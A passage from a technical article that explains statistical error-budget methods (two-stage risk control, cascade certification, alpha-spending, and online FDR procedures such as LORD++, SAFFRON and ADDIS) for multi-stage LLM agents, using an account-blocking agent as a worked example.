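Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, extend both methods to a search engine that first retrieves candidate documents and then ranks them. Retrieving everything would swamp the ranking model, while retrieving too little leaves it unable to produce a good list whatever its own threshold. The two stages therefore have separate limits,

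$$R_1(\lambda) \le \alpha_1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_2(\lambda, \gamma) \le \alpha_2,$$

and the risk of the ranking stage depends on the retrieval setting $\lambda$ as well as its own setting $\gamma$.

Their version of learn-then-test takes $m$ retrieval settings and tests each at level $\delta/m$. For every setting that passes, it tests the ranking settings in order, starting with the safest, again at $\delta/m$, and stops at the first failure. Each retrieval setting therefore starts its own sequence of tests. To certify a bad setting, the procedure must reject the first true null in some sequence. This happens with probability at most $\delta/m$ per sequence, and so at most $\delta$ over all $m$. With 20 settings per stage and $\delta = 10\%$, every test runs at 0.5%. Dividing $\delta$ equally among all 400 pairs of settings would mean running each test at 0.025%.

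The version based on conformal risk control first picks a $\lambda$ high enough that retrieval meets its limit and at least one ranking setting can meet the ranking limit. It then finds the smallest $\gamma$ that works with that $\lambda$. Because the same calibration cases determine both settings, the ranking guarantee is exact only as the calibration set grows without bound. To get a finite-sample guarantee, Xu and colleagues split the calibration cases between the stages and add an assumption.

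### Exact shares in a cascade of models

The stages' errors add up exactly in a cascade, which sends each query to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one only if the cheap model's confidence is too low. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss $Z_k$ that is 1 if a query reaches stage $k$ and the stage accepts its own wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. It averages this loss over all queries, including those that never reach the stage. If a stage accepts its answers to 10 of 100 queries and two are wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it contributes 2% to the system's risk.

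At most one stage accepts each query, so the contributions sum to the system's risk with nothing counted twice:

$$E[Z_{\text{system}}] = E[Z_1] + \dots + E[Z_K].$$

Their method, CompCRC, gives each stage a share $\alpha_k$ of the total. It builds candidate cascades on one set of data, fixes the shares and thresholds of each, and then chooses the most cost-effective candidate on a second set. Each stage gets its own fresh certification set, and passes if

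$$\frac{m_k + 1}{n_k + 1} \le \alpha_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the number of wrong answers the stage accepted among $n_k$ queries. If any stage fails, a fallback replaces the cascade. Correlated stages do not affect the guarantee, but it is an average that includes the occasions when certification fails and the loss counts as zero. If cascades passed only half the time, the ones that passed could have an average risk of up to twice the budget.

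The experiments ran three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag). With a total budget of 45%, every stage passed on all three. The table gives the share of 300 test queries with an accepted wrong answer.

| Test | CompCRC | One limit for the whole cascade | Middle model alone | Smallest budget at which CompCRC passed |
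|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 25.3% | 13.3% | 30% |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 40% |

CompCRC's advantage over a single limit is four to six queries per test, though it also cut the cost on HellaSwag by 30%. The middle model alone cost less than the certified cascade and made fewer errors on all three tests.

A budget of 45% also guarantees very little. On MMLU, the smallest model was wrong on 25% of queries, so returning all its answers would have met the limit. A budget suited to locking accounts would be much harder to certify. If Sun and colleagues had divided 5% in the same proportions as their 45%, the third stage would have received about 0.6% and could have accepted at most one wrong answer among its 384 certification queries.

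A cascade can also fail under fixed shares when its total error is well within the budget. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the stages' corrected error rates added up to 18.2%, but the third stage's rate was 3.12%, just over its 3.07% share. It would have passed with one fewer wrong answer. The other two stages had plenty of budget left, but the method cannot transfer it. However, checking each stage separately shows an operator which one to repair.

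The exact sum depends on each query getting its answer from a single stage. In the account-blocking agent, the detect stage can flag a harmless login, the investigate stage can misread the records, and the verify stage can approve the block, all in one case. Adding the stages' errors counts that case three times, so the sum is again only an upper bound, the union bound. A team could restore the exact sum by attributing each failure to the first stage that erred, but it would need to know the right output of every stage on its certification cases.

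The loss also doesn't count wrong answers from the fallback, so a pipeline that always fell back would have a certified risk of zero, however many of its answers were wrong. This omission made little difference in these tests, where the cascade used its fallback for only three queries, all on GSM8K.

### A budget for wrong actions

Instead of dividing a budget among stages, a designer can divide it among the reasons a final decision might be wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, do this for three language models that debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts on the leading answer or continues, and if it never becomes confident enough it defers to a person. The budget $\beta$ limits the probability that it acts and is wrong:

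$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

To decide whether to act, the system summarises the debate by the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the second. It finds the $k$ most similar calibration debates and computes how often their leading answers were right. It then subtracts one correction because those debates are not identical to the current one, and another because $k$ is finite. The result is a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right, and the system acts once this bound reaches $1-\alpha$.

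The first term, $\delta$, is the chance that the lower bound is too high because of an unlucky calibration sample. The second, $\alpha$, is the chance of a wrong answer even when the bound is correct. The third, $\varepsilon$, allows for information lost in the summary, since two debates can have the same probability and margin even if one rests on a much worse argument. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 3% and $\varepsilon$ to 2%. They don't prove that $\varepsilon$ or the correction for similarity is large enough, and their diagnostics can detect only values that are clearly too small.

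These terms leave little room for a strict budget. The largest neighbourhood they used was 512 debates, for which the sampling correction alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4 \times 3/0.03)}{2 \times 512}} \approx 7.6\%,$$

where 4 is the number of rounds and 3 the number of neighbourhood sizes. Even if all 512 leading answers were right, the bound could not exceed 92.4%. The system could therefore never act with a budget below about 12.6%.

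The budgets in the experiments were larger than that, and on the four benchmarks with the most data they ranged from 22% to 38%. On those benchmarks, the system acted on between 28% and 84% of questions, and 89% to 97% of those answers were correct. It used only 9% to 12% of each budget, but Wang and colleagues had chosen the budgets on training data so that it would use no more than a tenth. Every budget was also larger than the error rate the system would have had by acting on every final answer. On ARC's science questions, for example, a system that always acted after the first round would have been wrong about 4% of the time, against a budget of 22%.

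A plain confidence threshold, tuned to act on the same share of questions, had an accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the method's. The method's practical benefit is that an operator can choose an error budget and get a threshold without searching for one on each task. The protection that threshold gives depends on assumptions the operator can't fully check.

### Spending a budget on an endless sequence

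All these methods divide the budget among a known number of parts. An agent that keeps testing new hypotheses has no fixed number of tests, so equal shares, however small, would eventually add up to more than the budget. Alpha-spending solves this by shrinking the shares fast enough that their sum stays within the budget.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes it for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. Before the agent adopts an update, the update has to show a worthwhile improvement on at least one main goal and no serious loss on any protected ability. A false alarm here is an update that passes without meeting those requirements. Because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the $j$-th update can have the share

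$$\alpha_j = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2},$$

and the chance of ever adopting a bad update is at most $\alpha$ by the union bound. The agent may use earlier results to design its next update, provided that it freezes the update before anyone draws the data for testing it. It may not restart the count after a rejection.

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the first share is 3%, the tenth is 0.03% and the hundredth is 0.0003%. For a detector like those in the earlier example, whose scores are three standard deviations higher for real cases, the consequences are severe:

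| Test | Share of the budget | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 87% |
| 10th | 0.030% | 33% |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 6% |

If the designer knew there would be exactly 100 tests, each could get an equal share of 0.05% and would catch 39% of real cases. The shrinking shares are larger than this for the first seven tests and smaller for the other 93. Conformal p-values would also need about 329,000 harmless calibration cases to reach the level set for the hundredth test.

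More data can make up for a smaller share. For scores between 0 and 1, Lonkar calculates how many cases are enough to give an update a high chance of passing when its true effect exceeds the requirement by 0.1. For each of three tests, 84,564 cases are enough for the first update, 158,247 for the tenth and 231,929 for the hundredth. This number grows only with the logarithm of the update's position $j$, so the hundredth update takes less than three times as much data as the first. An agent that can run more trials of an update can collect this data, but an agent deciding whether to block an account has only existing records, so its later tests lose power.

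Four-fifths of those cases go to checking the automatic evaluator against a trusted reference. In Lonkar's simulations of 3,000 campaigns with ten updates each, an evaluator that overrated updates by 0.25 let at least one harmful update through in 2,997 campaigns. After correction for the evaluator's bias, none got through. However, with 5,000 cases in each sample, the corrected test accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates. When the cases used for the correction understated the bias, harmful updates got through in all 3,000 campaigns. The simulations used known effects, and Lonkar has not tried the procedure on a real agent.

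Alpha-spending never restores the error budget a test has used, even if the test makes a true discovery. This restriction is needed to limit the chance of even one false alarm, however many tests are run. A budget that grows with discoveries can limit only the proportion of flags that are false.

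## Error budgets for an endless stream of decisions

Online procedures let an agent keep testing indefinitely by tying its error budget to its discoveries. The account-blocking agent could use one as its final check. Each proposed block is then a hypothesis whose null is that the facts do not warrant the block. The procedure sets a test level $\alpha_i$ before it sees the p-value, and the agent blocks the account if $p_i \le \alpha_i$. Every flag at this stage triggers a block, so every false flag causes a spurious one. Proposing the same block again after a refusal counts as a new hypothesis and uses more of the budget.

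### Alpha-investing

*Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) treats the permitted error as a stock of "alpha-wealth", which starts at $W_0$, at most the target $\alpha$. Testing a proposal at level $a$ risks an amount $a/(1-a)$, which cannot exceed the current wealth. If the p-value is above $a$, the wealth falls by that amount. Otherwise, it rises by a reward of up to $\alpha$.

With a target of 5% and a starting wealth of 5%, a test at the 1% level puts 1.01% at risk. The wealth rises to 10% if the test raises a flag and falls to 3.99% if it doesn't.

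The stake looks odd, but it makes the error bound easy to prove. Let $R$ be the number of flags, $V$ the number of false ones and $W$ the current wealth. Set the reward to $\alpha$ and follow the quantity $\alpha R - V - W$. When the block is unwarranted, a flag lowers this quantity by 1, which happens with probability at most $a$. Otherwise the lost stake raises it by $a/(1-a)$. The average change is therefore at least

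$$-a + (1-a)\,\frac{a}{1-a} = 0.$$

When the block is warranted, the quantity can't fall at all. Its average thus never drops below its starting value of $-W_0$, and since wealth is never negative,

$$E[V] \le \alpha E[R] + W_0 \le \alpha\,(E[R] + 1).$$

This controls the mFDR with a constant of 1 in the denominator. The argument requires each null p-value to be valid given the earlier decisions. Foster and Stine partly offset the mFDR's weakness as a target by showing that the bound also holds at every discovery.

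### LOND and LORD++

Later procedures are easier to understand through an estimate of the false share than through stakes. Write $R(t)$ for the number of flags among the first $t$ proposals. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, define

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(t) = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_t}{\max(R(t), 1)}.$$

An unwarranted proposal tested at level $\alpha_j$ gets a false flag with probability at most $\alpha_j$, so the numerator is at least the expected number of false flags. It's usually larger because it also includes the test levels for warranted blocks. A procedure that always keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$ controls the mFDR. It also controls the FDR if the p-values are independent and an extra flag never lowers a later test level.

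The first procedure to control the FDR online was LOND (levels based on number of discoveries), which Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, introduced. The designer chooses shares $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ that add up to $\alpha$, as in alpha-spending, and multiplies each by the number of flags so far plus one:

$$\alpha_i = \beta_i\,(R(i-1) + 1).$$

If proposal $i$ gets a flag, the total number of flags is at least $R(i-1)+1$. A false flag on proposal $i$ therefore adds at most $\alpha_i/(R(i-1)+1) = \beta_i$ to the FDR on average, and these contributions sum to at most $\alpha$. Because of the added 1, the estimate above can briefly exceed $\alpha$. A slightly stricter version multiplies by $\max(R(i-1), 1)$ instead, which always keeps the estimate within the limit.

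LOND's weakness is that $\beta_i$ keeps shrinking, however many discoveries the agent makes. Javanmard and Montanari's second procedure, LORD (levels based on recent discovery), restarts the sequence of levels after each flag. Ramdas and colleagues developed this approach into LORD++, in which every flag starts its own series of payments:

$$\alpha_i = \underbrace{W_0\,\gamma_i}_{\text{starting wealth}} + \underbrace{(\alpha - W_0)\,\gamma_{i-\tau_1}}_{\text{first flag}} + \underbrace{\alpha\,(\gamma_{i-\tau_2} + \gamma_{i-\tau_3} + \dots)}_{\text{later flags}}.$$

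Here $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th flag, only flags before proposal $i$ count, and the shares $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ decrease over time and sum to 1. The first flag adds less to the error budget than later flags because $\max(R(t),1)$ is 1 both before and after it, so it does not increase the total budget the limit allows. An older version of LORD adds only $\alpha - W_0$ for every flag. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) uses that more conservative rule as an error budget for AI-run research.

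### Ten proposed blocks

Suppose the agent proposes ten blocks, with $\alpha = 5\%$ and $W_0 = 2.5\%$. For easy arithmetic, let the shares be $\gamma_j = 1/(j(j+1))$, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Let LOND use $\beta_j = \alpha\gamma_j$.

| Proposal | p-value | LOND level | LOND | LORD++ level | LORD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.50% | | 1.25% | |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.83% | Block | 0.42% | Block |
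| 3 | 1.2% | 0.83% | | 1.46% | Block |
| 4 | 60% | 0.50% | | 3.04% | |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.33% | Block | 1.13% | Block |
| 6 | 2% | 0.36% | | 3.10% | Block |
| 7 | 45% | 0.27% | | 3.71% | |
| 8 | 75% | 0.21% | | 1.51% | |
| 9 | 4% | 0.17% | | 0.86% | |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.14% | | 0.56% | Block |

At proposal 3, LOND takes its third share, $5\%/12 \approx 0.42\%$, and doubles it to about 0.83% because there has been one flag. LORD++ adds $2.5\%/12 \approx 0.21\%$ from the starting wealth to $2.5\%/2 = 1.25\%$ from the flag one step earlier. Its level of about 1.46% is high enough to flag a p-value of 1.2%, and the new flag raises the levels for the next tests.

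LORD++ blocks five accounts and LOND blocks two. Alpha-spending with the same shares would block only the second. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, given all ten p-values at once, would block the same five as LORD++.

The result depends heavily on the order of arrival, though. With the same ten p-values in reverse order, LORD++ blocks only one account. It flags the 0.3% at the start, but three high p-values follow, and the level has fallen to 0.14% by the time the 0.2% arrives in sixth place.

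These shares fall quickly, from 50% of the wealth for the first test to 0.01% for the hundredth. The default sequence in software from Bioconductor, a repository of statistical packages, falls more slowly, from about 5% to 0.04%. A slower sequence leaves more for later tests but makes early discoveries harder.

Over a long stream, LORD++ uses nearly all the error budget it gains, so its average test level is roughly $\alpha$ times the fraction of proposals it flags. If it flags half of them, the average level is about 2.5%. If it flags one in a hundred, the level drops to 0.05%, and most weak evidence will fail. The procedure therefore works better late in a pipeline, after earlier stages have removed most of the harmless cases. LOND does much worse. With these shares, its level at the thousandth proposal would be 0.0025% even if it had flagged half of the earlier ones.

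### A limit on the average share of errors

Suppose proposal 6 is the payroll clerk's account. Then one of the five blocks is wrong, so the false share is 20%, even though the limit is 5% and the estimate after ten proposals is 3.4%. The procedure has still worked correctly, because the FDR is an average over all the streams that might have occurred, and in many of them the false share is zero.

The guarantee gives the clerk little protection. At proposal 6, an unwarranted block had a 3.1% chance of going through, and a LORD++ level can approach 5% after a run of flags. The guarantee also doesn't cap the number of wrong blocks. An agent that blocks 10,000 accounts may wrongly block about 500 on average and still meet a 5% limit.

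If a stream contains no real takeovers, the same guarantee is very strict. The FDR then equals the FWER, so a 5% limit means at least a 95% chance that the agent never blocks anyone, however long it runs. When the stream does contain takeovers, detecting them correctly allows for some errors later.

Some wrong actions do more damage than others, so Ramdas and colleagues let the designer give each hypothesis a weight. An account lockout might count ten times as much as ending one session. However, the weight applies to correct flags as well as false ones, and their rule multiplies the test threshold by it, so a heavier weight makes an action easier to take at a given base level. A designer worried about lockouts would want the opposite. The penalty for a heavier weight comes afterwards, as a smaller reward relative to the weight and less power in later tests.

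### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD++ charges the full test level for every proposal, including the warranted ones, which can't produce a false flag. SAFFRON tries to charge only for unwarranted proposals. It can't tell which those are, but a null p-value is often large, whereas a real takeover usually gives a small one. SAFFRON therefore picks a cut-off $\lambda$, such as 0.5, and keeps a different estimate below $\alpha$:

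$$\frac{1}{\max(R(t),1)} \sum_{j \le t} \frac{\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{p_j > \lambda\}}{1-\lambda}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If null p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of them exceed 0.5, and SAFFRON deducts twice as much from the error budget for each of those. An unwarranted proposal therefore uses the same amount of the budget on average as before, but a proposal with strong evidence uses none. The update rule is like that of LORD++, except that the levels are multiplied by $1-\lambda$, can't exceed $\lambda$, and move down the sequence of shares only after a p-value above $\lambda$.

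On the ten proposals, SAFFRON with $\lambda = 0.5$ blocks the same five accounts as LORD++, but its test level at the tenth proposal is 1.25%, compared with 0.56% for LORD++. The higher level is partly luck, because only two of the ten p-values exceeded 0.5.

SAFFRON loses this advantage when null p-values are conservative, meaning that they cluster near 1. ADDIS discards every p-value above a second cut-off $\tau$ without using any error budget. Only tests with p-values between $\lambda$ and $\tau$ use budget, and each uses its level divided by $\tau - \lambda$ instead of $1-\lambda$. The table shows the average budget used by a test at level $a$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for SAFFRON, and $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$ for ADDIS.

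| Kind of proposal | LORD++ | SAFFRON | ADDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted, with a p-value that is always small | $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| Unwarranted, with evenly spread p-values | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| Unwarranted, with 80% of p-values above 0.5 and the rest evenly spread below it | $a$ | $1.6a$ | $0.4a$ |

ADDIS can safely discard p-values above $\tau$ without lowering its test level only if the remaining null p-values, divided by $\tau$, are still valid p-values. An ordinary valid p-value may fail this condition. Suppose a certain trace appears in 0.1% of ordinary accounts, and the agent's e-value is 1,000 if it finds the trace and 0 if it doesn't. The p-value $1/e$, capped at 1, is then 0.1% for one harmless account in a thousand and 1 for the others. ADDIS discards the others without lowering its test level, which starts at about 0.27% with Bioconductor's default shares. Because 0.1% is below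 that level, ADDIS is practically certain to block a harmless account if it tests enough of them.

### When the wealth runs out

All these procedures can reach a point where they hardly ever flag anything again. With Bioconductor's default shares and $W_0 = 2.5\%$, LORD++ tests the thousandth proposal at a significance level of about one in a million if it has flagged nothing before. At that level, a detector whose scores are three standard deviations higher for real takeovers would catch only 4% of them.

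Ramdas and colleagues call this alpha-death. In their simulation, only 1% of hypotheses were real discoveries, and once the wealth ran out, the procedure found nothing for the rest of the run. An attacker could cause alpha-death by triggering a long series of harmless but suspicious-looking events before the real intrusion.

The opposite problem, piggybacking, follows a run of easy discoveries. Suppose the agent correctly blocks 100 accounts during a large attack. Those blocks allow the procedure's test levels to total $100 \times 5\% = 5$, enough for up to about five wrong blocks. If every later proposal is unwarranted, every block after the attack is wrong, but the overall false share stays near 5%.

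To counter piggybacking, Ramdas and colleagues give old flags less weight. A flag made $s$ tests ago counts as $\delta^s$ of a flag, and the decaying-memory FDR is the expected ratio of weighted false flags to all weighted flags. With $\delta = 0.99$, a flag loses half its weight after 69 tests. The decaying-memory version of LORD++ shrinks each old reward by the same factor. In a simulation where most of the first 1,000 hypotheses were real and most of the next 1,000 were not, ordinary LORD++ showed a large spike in recent false discoveries after the change. Decaying memory reduced the spike considerably but somewhat lowered power in the second half.

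Forgetting old rewards does not refill an empty budget, so the procedure has a second remedy. When the budget is nearly gone, it stops testing until the weighted number of past flags is close to zero, then restarts with a fresh budget. In a simulation, it restarted once that number fell below 0.1, which takes about 230 steps from a starting value of 1.

During such a pause, the account-blocking agent would have to pass its proposals to people. Restarting also removes the limit on the share of blocks that are wrong over the agent's lifetime. Each restart adds another 2.5% of starting wealth, so a hundred restarts without a real takeover could produce two or three wrong blocks and no correct ones. *Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026), which applies online testing to epidemic data, still lists alpha-death and piggybacking as known problems.

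### Investigations that overlap

The rules so far assume that each test finishes before the next begins, but a busy agent may investigate 20 accounts at once. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, show why the agent can't calculate each level from only the tests that have finished. If all 20 investigations start before any ends, each one gets the first level, which is 1.25% in the earlier example, so the levels add up to 25%. If all 20 accounts are harmless and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 22%, far above the 5% limit. In the paper's simulation of LORD with overlapping tests, this method kept the FDR within 5% only when at least 40% of the hypotheses were real discoveries.

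Their remedy assumes the worst about unfinished tests. It counts each test's level as spent from the start and adds a reward only after a flag. For SAFFRON, it also assumes that each unfinished p-value will be above $\lambda$. The levels are therefore lower than if the agent worked through the cases one by one, but the agent finishes sooner. If the number of simultaneous tests grows without limit, no rewards arrive in time and the procedure behaves like alpha-spending.

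An agent could avoid this pessimism by assigning each investigation's level at the end, provided the test doesn't need the level sooner. Many sequential tests need it at the start because it determines when they stop.

Zrnic and colleagues mainly prove control of the mFDR. If several agents each keep their mFDR below 5%, the mFDR of their combined flags is also below 5% (apart from the small constants in the denominator), a practical advantage that the FDR lacks.

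### Decisions that can wait

Some actions don't have to happen at once. An agent might limit a suspicious account's payments immediately and have an hour to decide on a full block. Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, uses that time to reconsider earlier refusals. Each hypothesis stays active until its deadline, and after each new p-value the procedure looks for the largest set of flags in which every member that is still active satisfies

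$$p_i \le \beta_i \times (\text{total number of flags}).$$

Proposal 3 in the example has a p-value of 1.2%, so LOND did not flag it at a level of 0.83%. If the deadline for proposal 3 is after proposal 5, the agent can reconsider it once the strong evidence for proposal 5 has arrived. Flagging proposals 2, 3 and 5 would make three flags, which raises the level for proposal 3 to $3 \times 0.42\% = 1.25\%$, so the agent blocks that account as well.

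The method reduces to LOND when every decision is immediate, and to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when every decision can wait until the end and the error budget is split equally. The method can later flag something it first declined to flag, but it never withdraws a flag, which suits actions that are hard to undo.

Another way to use a short delay is to collect proposals for an hour and decide on them together. However, if the agent runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% on each batch, the false share over all batches can be far above 5%. Suppose one hour in a hundred contains a real takeover, and the agent catches it. Each of the other 99 hours has up to a 5% chance of at least one false flag, so the agent could make about five wrong blocks for every correct one.

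Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, found this inflation in simulations with 3,000 hypotheses and batches of 10, 100 and 1,000. Their method, Batch-BH, still runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on each batch but varies the level $\alpha_s$ so that

$$\sum_{s} \alpha_s\,\frac{R_s^+}{R_s^+ + \text{flags in all other batches}} \le \alpha.$$

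Here $R_s^+$ is the largest number of flags that batch $s$ could have had if one of its p-values had been zero. It is usually one more than the actual number. A batch with no flags uses up its full level if no other batch has flags, and less as other batches flag more. With a single batch, the agent can use the whole 5% at once, as in the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With one proposal per batch, the rule is almost the same as LORD's. Larger batches detect more because each decision draws on more p-values, but spending an hour collecting a batch also gives an intruder an hour to act.

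### Evidence that keeps arriving

An investigating agent may also gather more evidence on each case while new cases come in. An e-process provides a p-value that remains valid throughout:

$$p_t = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\text{largest value of the e-process so far}}\right).$$

The e-process in the earlier four-query example reached 42.7, which gives a p-value of 2.3%. That would block proposal 4, whose LORD++ level is 3.04%, but not proposal 5, whose level of 1.13% requires the e-process to reach 89. Each level stays fixed while its investigation runs.

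Yao, Sun and Gang (2025), in *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference*, go further and let the levels of running tests rise. Their method, SAVA, compares two options, A and B, in each case. At every decision time it can choose A, choose B, collect more data, or drop the case. Each choice after the first adds $\alpha/k$ to the levels of the next $k$ cases, including those already in progress. To avoid duplication, the error estimate counts each case once, at the highest level it has received. A case's level may depend only on cases that started earlier, and Yao and colleagues give counterexamples in which the error rate exceeds its limit without this restriction.

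They argue that SAVA avoids alpha-death because one option is always better, so with enough data nearly every case ends in a choice, and every choice earns new wealth. This makes sense for comparing two versions of a web page. An account-blocking agent could imitate it by treating "block" and "clear" as the two options, so that clearing a harmless account also earns wealth. But the 5% limit would then apply to all decisions together. With 990 clearances and ten blocks, it would allow 50 wrong decisions, which could include all ten blocks. If only blocks count as discoveries, a long run of harmless accounts can still exhaust the wealth.

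### Certifying an agent again and again

The same budgeting problem arises when someone tests the agent itself. Each time a company changes an agent or withdraws it after a failure, the agent may have to pass a new audit before it returns to service. The null hypothesis is that the agent fails too often, so a false alarm means certifying an agent that does.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) compares three ways of budgeting these audits by simulating 5,000 sequences of 24 audits. Each audit had 400 tasks and a maximum acceptable failure rate of 5%. An agent had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a true failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its rate was exactly 5%, the hardest unacceptable case to detect. One schedule halved the test level at each audit, another kept it at 5%, and the third used alpha-investing.

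| Schedule | Acceptable agents certified | Sequences with a false certificate | mFDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Resetting to 5% | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

When the unacceptable agents failed 8% of tasks, false certificates almost disappeared under every schedule, but the halving schedule still certified only 21% of the acceptable agents. The simulations used artificial failure rates and tested no real agents.

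According to deVadoss, alpha-investing lets certification continue with a useful guarantee, while resetting gives no guarantee across audits. In these results, however, resetting did slightly better than investing on every measure, probably because of piggybacking. Acceptable agents were common, so investing built up wealth and used it on lenient tests. Resetting certified about 4% of unacceptable agents. The table implies that investing certified about 6%, which is possible only if its average significance level was above 5%.

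Resetting did well because 70% of the agents were acceptable. If only 10% were acceptable, the same 4% error rate would produce about 0.8 false certificates and 2.3 correct ones per sequence, so roughly a quarter of all certificates would be false. Alpha-investing would still keep its mFDR below 5%, so a regulator who doesn't know how many bad agents will apply has good reason to prefer it.

Halving is also an unusually severe form of alpha-spending. By the 24th audit, the level is about three in a billion, so an agent passes only if it completes all 400 tasks without a failure, which an acceptable agent does about 0.03% of the time. Lonkar proposed a slower schedule for self-modifying agents, in which the level shrinks with the square of the audit's number. Under that schedule, the level at the 24th audit would be about 0.005%, so an agent could fail up to four tasks and still pass, and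 about 10% of acceptable agents would pass. The chance of ever issuing a false certificate would still be limited to 5%.

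## What dependence between stages does to p-value guarantees

For LORD++ and SAFFRON, the FDR guarantee requires independent p-values, while the mFDR guarantee requires only that each p-value be valid given the earlier decisions. The stages of an agent share data, models and history, so a designer can't assume either condition holds.

### Where the dependence comes from

The most obvious source of dependence is shared evidence. In the payroll clerk's case, every stage read about the same hotel address and new laptop, and facts that mislead one stage will probably mislead the next. A single innocent event can also make logins to many accounts look odd, as when 200 employees attend a conference in Lisbon.

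Stages that run on the same base model share its weaknesses, and switching to another model may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but wrong answers often won the vote.

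*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so upgrading both the investigator and the verifier could make them less independent. None of these studies measured false alarms in a security pipeline, but they give little reason to assume that errors in one would be independent.

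Agents also choose what to test based on earlier results. A flag on one account may lead the agent to examine everyone who shares its office network, and the verify stage receives only cases that earlier stages flagged. Zrnic and colleagues point out that tests that run at the same time often use overlapping data.

### Testing the same evidence twice

Suppose that the detect stage flags an alert when its p-value is at most $a_1$, and that the verify stage tests the same p-value again at level $a_2$. If harmless alerts have evenly spread p-values, a false alarm passes the second test with probability

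$$P(p \le a_2 \mid p \le a_1) = \min\left(1, \frac{a_2}{a_1}\right).$$

With both levels at 5%, every false alarm from the first stage also passes the second, so the second check adds nothing. A team that tested the verify stage on ordinary harmless alerts would still measure a 5% false positive rate and could miss the problem. With $a_2 = 1\%$, a fifth of the first stage's false alarms pass the second, so 1% of harmless alerts get through both. A single test at 1% would let through the same share, while independent stages would let through only 0.05%.

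Partly overlapping evidence falls in between. If the two stages' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 and both stages test at 5%, the second stage passes about 24% of the first stage's false alarms.

The second stage's p-value is valid among all harmless alerts but not among those that the first stage flagged. The correct value for a flagged alert is $p/a_1$, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1 when the alert is harmless. A team gets this correction automatically if it calibrates the verify stage on harmless alerts that the detect stage has flagged. Testing $p/a_1$ at 5% means requiring $p \le 0.25\%$. With the earlier detector, whose scores are three standard deviations higher for real takeovers, this test catches 58% of real takeovers. Two stages with independent evidence would catch 83% at the same 0.25% false alarm rate.

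Without the correction, an online procedure can fail completely. Suppose the agent uses LORD++ with a 5% limit as its final check, but gives it the detect stage's p-values for flagged alerts. These are all at most 5%, so a harmless proposal tested at level $\alpha_i$ passes with probability $\alpha_i/5\%$, which is 20 times what the guarantee assumes. Each pass raises the later levels, which lets more proposals pass, so the levels climb towards 5%, where everything passes. In the earlier example, 85% of the detect stage's flags were false, so about 85% of the agent's blocks would eventually be wrong.

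Another fix is to count every alert as a test and assign a p-value of 1 to those the detect stage dropped. This makes the p-values valid again, but LORD++ must spread its error budget over 1,000 tests instead of about 58.

Reusing evidence after a refusal is less dangerous. Zrnic and colleagues show that a p-value which failed at level $a$ can be tested again at a higher level $u$, because a harmless case then passes with probability

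$$\frac{u-a}{1-a} \le u.$$

A harmless case whose p-value misses a 1% threshold has about a 2% chance of meeting a 3% threshold when the same p-value is tested again. The first test has already ruled out the smallest p-values, so the second is stricter than its 3% threshold suggests.

This holds only if the agent tests the same claim again. Suppose it fails to show that an attacker controls an account, then uses the same score to test the opposite claim, that the owner does. The two p-values add up to 1, so the first failure rules out the largest values of the second. If both tests are at the 5% level, the second then has a false alarm rate of up to 5.3%.

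### Which guarantee needs which assumption

The condition that fails when a stage retests flagged cases is conditional validity. For a harmless case, it requires

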